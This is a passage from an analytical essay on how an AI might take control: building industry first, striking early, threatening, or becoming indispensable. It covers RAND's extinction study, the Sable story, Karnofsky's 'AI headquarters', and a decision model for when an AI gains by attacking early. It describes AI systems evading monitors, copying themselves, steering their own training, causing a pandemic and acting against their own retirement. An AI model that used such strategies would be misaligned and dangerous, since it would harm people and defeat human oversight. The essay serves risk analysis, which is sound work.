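The two sides' estimates are closer than they seem. Companies have made about 60,000 modern humanoids so far, so reaching 100 million would take about eleven doublings. Lee's ten to twenty years would mean one doubling every 11 to 22 months, and the faster end of that range is about the same as Davidson and Hadshar's initial pace. But Lee doesn't think anyone has a good enough prototype yet, while Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to keep getting faster.

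Denain and Rivière's own forecast assumes that demand explodes at the end of 2027, that ordinary people manage the build-up, and that robots don't help to build robots. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month about one year after superintelligence arrives, which is slightly more than Denain and Rivière think plausible after three years. Even in China, building the factories could take half of that first year or more, and Tesla's experience suggests that output would then rise slowly. Reaching a million a month in three or four years seems much more realistic, provided the robots can do the work. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but for most of that time the AI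 would need gear makers, miners and port workers to keep supplying it.

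## Whether a takeover needs its own industry or only one decisive attack

An AI that still needs gear makers, miners and port workers would harm itself by killing them. In *AI 2027*, the AIs wait until robots can do the work, but that is only one of four routes a takeover could follow:

1. Build first: the AI acquires its own industry and attacks once it no longer needs people.
2. Strike early: the AI attacks while it still depends on the human economy, then rebuilds with a few robots or with survivors who work for it.
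3. Threaten: the AI gets its way because it could do enormous damage, and never has to do it.
4. Become indispensable: people rely on the AI so heavily that it has no need to attack or threaten anyone.

One route can lead into another. Agent-5 spends two years making itself indispensable before its successor attacks. An AI that wants to build industry first may not need to do much persuading. As Rodriguez summarises Kokotajlo's view, people will want to build a robot economy run by superintelligence anyway, because whoever does so first will gain enormous economic and military advantages.

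### Killing everyone is harder than taking control

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Their standard was also hard to meet, since a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

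The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. For only 5,000 to survive, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.7 million, including those who isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it. The team still couldn't rule this out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that climate heating came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. But it would take secret manufacturing on an industrial scale, and the team was unsure what AI would add.

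They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would need the last because no single attack would reach everyone. The AI would have to hunt down isolated survivors after most of the people who ran its power stations had died, and the team thought its infrastructure would almost certainly have shut down by then. Vermeer calls extinction by AI very hard but not impossible, and he doesn't think the risk is a reason to halt AI development.

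An AI would not need its own industry to take control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning on its own, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of it. An AI could do all of these while people still ran all the power stations.

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, is that an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam, which by the group's figures killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once an AI was in control, the group argues, it could kill the rest by any means and over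 any period.

Rotterdam is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the German army was already in the Netherlands. Britain, which the German army had not reached, kept fighting through bombing that killed more than 40,000 civilians. People might also keep fighting an AI that could frighten them but not occupy territory. But the objection is right that an AI could take control first and meet RAND's fourth requirement later. RAND's conclusion applies mainly to an AI that tries to kill everyone while it still needs them.

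### An attack that leaves most workers alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI with this problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic has its new AI, Sable, work on mathematics overnight on 200,000 chips. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors don't recognise, and Sable shapes its thoughts so that the next round of training will reinforce its plans. After Galvanic releases it to corporate customers, Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it unwatched on 2,000 chips. It earns money as a freelancer, runs scams, and has a human go-between put some advanced robots in a remote barn.

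At this stage of Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable is not a superintelligence. It can't safely redesign itself, because changing its neural network might change its goals. Other laboratories are developing AIs that could become rivals, some on computer networks Sable can't reach. Sable wants to weaken people's control without losing the power stations and chip plants they run. It therefore causes a pandemic whose victims need individual treatments. The public version of Sable can design these, so Sable can choose whom to save.

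Within six months, a tenth of the world's population has died. People devote every available chip to running Sable, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely. It becomes a superintelligence, builds molecular machines in about a week and no longer needs people. The remaining people die, possibly as a side effect of the heat from its power plants.

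Sable strikes early but keeps most of the human economy running, so it doesn't have to survive without one. It also makes people dependent on Sable. The death toll matters a great deal to such a plan. Suppose each of 1,000 vital plants has five people who know how to run it. If a disaster kills a tenth of the population at random, there is only about a 1 percent chance that any plant loses all five. If it kills half, about 31 plants will lose all five, and other plants that rely on them may stop too.

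The survivors also have to cooperate. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee said he hoped people wouldn't put up with an AI telling them exactly what to do. Sable's patients have a strong reason to obey it, but only because no other AI can treat them. A second capable AI that people trusted would take away most of Sable's leverage, and defences like those Buterin proposes might contain the outbreak before Sable gained any.

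Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that people could stop Sable at many of the obstacles it overcomes. Galvanic could secure its model better, biology laboratories could be stricter about access, and cheap AI monitors could read a system's memories and messages. He also finds everyone else in the story implausibly passive. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame Sable's hacking on people, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

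Kraus thought this especially unlikely in a world whose AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis. Sable can solve it but doesn't, to avoid attracting attention. The real world is more alert than the one in the story, since government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities. But some of the story's carelessness is believable. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems.

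Yudkowsky and Soares present the plot as one arbitrary route among many that end the same way, not as a forecast, in *Why did you pick this setup?* on the book's website. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. That faster version would make the pandemic unnecessary, but it depends more on a new superintelligence inventing its own molecular industry almost at once. Kraus suspects this would still be hard, particularly for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

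### When striking early beats waiting

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. If an AI cares only about ending up in control, and all failures are equally bad for it, striking early is better than waiting when:

(chance an early strike works) × (chance the AI survives without the human economy) > (chance a later strike works) × (1 − risk of being stopped meanwhile)

Suppose an early strike has a 60 percent chance of working, and the AI has a 20 percent chance of surviving afterward if it does. Striking early then gives the AI a 12 percent chance of lasting control. If a later strike would have a 95 percent chance of securing lasting control, waiting is better unless the risk of being stopped before then is above about 87 percent. If the chance of surviving after a successful early strike rises to 90 percent, that threshold falls to about 43 percent.

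These numbers are only illustrative. The two camps disagree most about the survival figure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to replace human industry within weeks, which would put the figure close to 1. Lee thinks developing such technology could take decades, which would put it close to 0 for an AI that attacks soon. A plan like Sable's is meant to raise the figure by keeping enough of the workforce alive.

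People also dispute the strikes' chances of success. A new weapon would have to work the first time, without a full-scale test, so 0.6 may be much too high for an early strike. Buterin would probably dispute the 0.95 for a later strike, because defenders can improve while the AI waits. If a later strike had only a 0.5 chance, an AI with a 0.9 chance of surviving until then should strike early, and so should an AI that nobody was going to stop.

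The risk in the formula covers the whole wait. The table converts the thresholds into yearly risks, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Chance of surviving an early strike | Total risk above which striking early is better | Yearly risk, three-year wait | Yearly risk, ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 50% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 17% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 4.5% |

Slow factory building is therefore only partly reassuring. It keeps the AI dependent on people for longer, but it also gives people more years to catch it, so even a modest yearly risk of being caught could make an early strike look better than waiting.

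A model that leaves out an AI's dependence on people makes the AI seem much more impatient. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that weighs the chance that people will shut it down against a fixed loss from confronting them, and it assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If the loss is small, even a slight risk of shutdown is enough reason to attack.

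Nuclear strategy offers a better comparison. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the attacker's loss from attacking, apart from retaliation. If *D* is 100 and *I* is negligible, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 25 when π is 0.8, or more than 400 when π is 0.2. For an AI that depends on people, a failing power grid would count as damage in the same way as retaliation. Disarming the enemy wouldn't prevent that damage, because the AI's own attack would cause it.

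### Reasons to hurry

Rivals and the risk of being replaced both give an AI reason not to wait. Sable attacks partly because a military laboratory might build something that could defeat it. *Can the AI afford to wait?* notes that developers may retrain a model so that its goals change, or drop it because a competitor's model is better or because the board has fired the chief executive. An AI that expects this may have to choose between attacking before it is strong enough and never getting the chance.

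Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of being retired before it can build its own industry. With the other numbers as before, and a 20 percent chance of surviving, an early strike would be worth trying if it had even a 5 percent chance of working. Most such attempts would fail, so people would get some warning. In *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a participant in an online discussion argues that we should expect these failed attempts if each model's goals differ from its successor's, since a model with nothing to gain from waiting should act while it can.

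That warning may never come if a model expects its successor to share its goals. Agent-4 designs its own successor and Sable influences its own training, so both can wait. Developers could make waiting less attractive by ensuring that models don't control the training of later ones. But a model that can't count on its successor to share its goals has more reason to risk an early takeover attempt, so developers would want to remove that control while their models were still too weak to succeed.

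Discovering an AI's takeover plot can lead it to attack immediately instead of waiting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will become more powerful than they are, and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side's precautions make the other more afraid. Once a plot is known, the AI's risk of being stopped rises towards 100 percent, and almost any attack becomes better for it than waiting. Investigators who find strong evidence of a plot would therefore be safer cutting off the system's access before they argue publicly about what to do with it.

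The model also assumes that the AI wants to survive. It might instead have a goal that it can achieve once and for all, or be following the orders of someone who wants as many people as possible to die. For such an AI, the survival term is 1, as in the last row of the table. Such goals are probably uncommon, since most aims that would lead an AI to seek power, such as doing research or colonising space, require it to keep running. But an AI with such a goal would not be deterred by its need for power-station workers. It would probably still fail to cause human extinction, because it would shut down before it could reach the last survivors.

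### A base that people hesitate to attack

Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people if enough of them worked together. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Those AIs could earn money to run more copies.

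People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's AIs first need a safe "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies to buy property for them, or use a company's data centre while faking their assigned work. They might also make a deal with a government. From there they could build up enough weapons and allies that other countries would hesitate to attack them, as countries now hesitate to attack many small states. Other people might not realise how serious the threat was until it was too late.

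The headquarters would be hard to hide if it held around 300 million copies. Running them on good current AI chips, which perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, would take about 30 gigawatts, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors. A secret site drawing one megawatt could run only about 10,000 copies, which might be enough for hacking and planning but would not give the AIs an advantage in numbers. Karnofsky also allows for AIs that hide inside ordinary data centres, where their electricity use would look normal, though the owners could still turn them off.

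A participant in *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that people could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year, or that so many would be useful outside a few kinds of work. But the participant thinks a takeover is plausible without that many. The AIs most need a place that people can't or won't shut down, and 10,000 copies might find one if a government wanted to host them.

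*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023) summarises the researcher Carl Shulman's view that an AI could threaten mutual destruction while offering technology and other advantages to countries that cooperate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman stressed that hacking would have to come first in many of these plans. By the time an AI controls territory or armed robots, it has already done many things that its overseers should have caught, so it must have got around them somehow.

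The great advantage of a threat over an attack is that the workers stay alive and the power stays on. But a threat is hard to make believable. If carrying it out would leave the AI without electricity, a government might assume the AI was bluffing, so threats of limited damage would be more convincing. People who have been threatened also know whom to prepare against. If they had a 2 percent chance each month of finding a way to disarm the AI, they would have slightly better than even odds of doing so within three years. An AI that relied on threats would need to use that time to gain something more secure, such as an ally with an army.

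### Conquest with other people's armies

Some conquerors have won far from home with hardly any industry to support them. Kokotajlo (2020) describes three from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon.

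Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only moderately better technology and strategy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He imagines an AI version in which people with AI advisers win a war against people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

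Many historians would give the local allies more of the credit. A commenter on the talk cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on how Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and looking for allies against their rivals. When Cortés attacked the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The conquest was largely a Mexican war that Cortés joined. Afterwards the Spaniards ruled through local elites and existing tribute systems, and took a very long time to gain more direct control.

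The other part of the reply is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. However, Afonso took ports, not whole empires, and got more support from home. Kokotajlo also acknowledged in the talk that perhaps a dozen other expeditions in the Americas had found little and starved, so the famous successes make conquest look easier than it was.

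The comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico fits an AI that wins allies much better than it fits one that strikes early. Spaniards cut off from home could eat local maize, but an AI needs chips and electricity to run. The Spaniards also needed local people to work and pay tribute, so the epidemics that helped them win left them short of labour later. Today, a government that wanted an advantage over a neighbour could ally with an AI, as the city of Tlaxcala allied with Cortés against the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges. A government allied with an AI might likewise benefit for years before it realised that the AI was in charge.

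### Control without an attack

People might also lose control without anyone attacking or threatening them. Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that AI agents better than people at every job would also be better investors, negotiators and political campaigners. If those agents had their own goals, they could gain money and influence by the ordinary means people use now. Grace thinks they might win "in a trillion small familiar ways", with unemployment just the easiest part to see.

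People can keep power after they stop working. Retired people own a lot of property and vote in large numbers, and governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. But they rely on courts, police officers and younger workers to uphold those rights. If AIs did those jobs too, people would keep their property only as long as the AIs chose to respect it. People could then lose everything, but the AIs might instead respect the law, or leave people comfortable because doing so would take few resources.

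This route requires the least physical capability from an AI, because people keep running the power stations until they decide to automate them. It is also the slowest if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how organisations adopt technology. People could reverse the handover, but that would get harder with time. A country that handed its tax system to an AI could take it back after a year, when the old staff still remembered how to run it. After twenty years, it would first have to train people to do work that nobody in the country had ever done.
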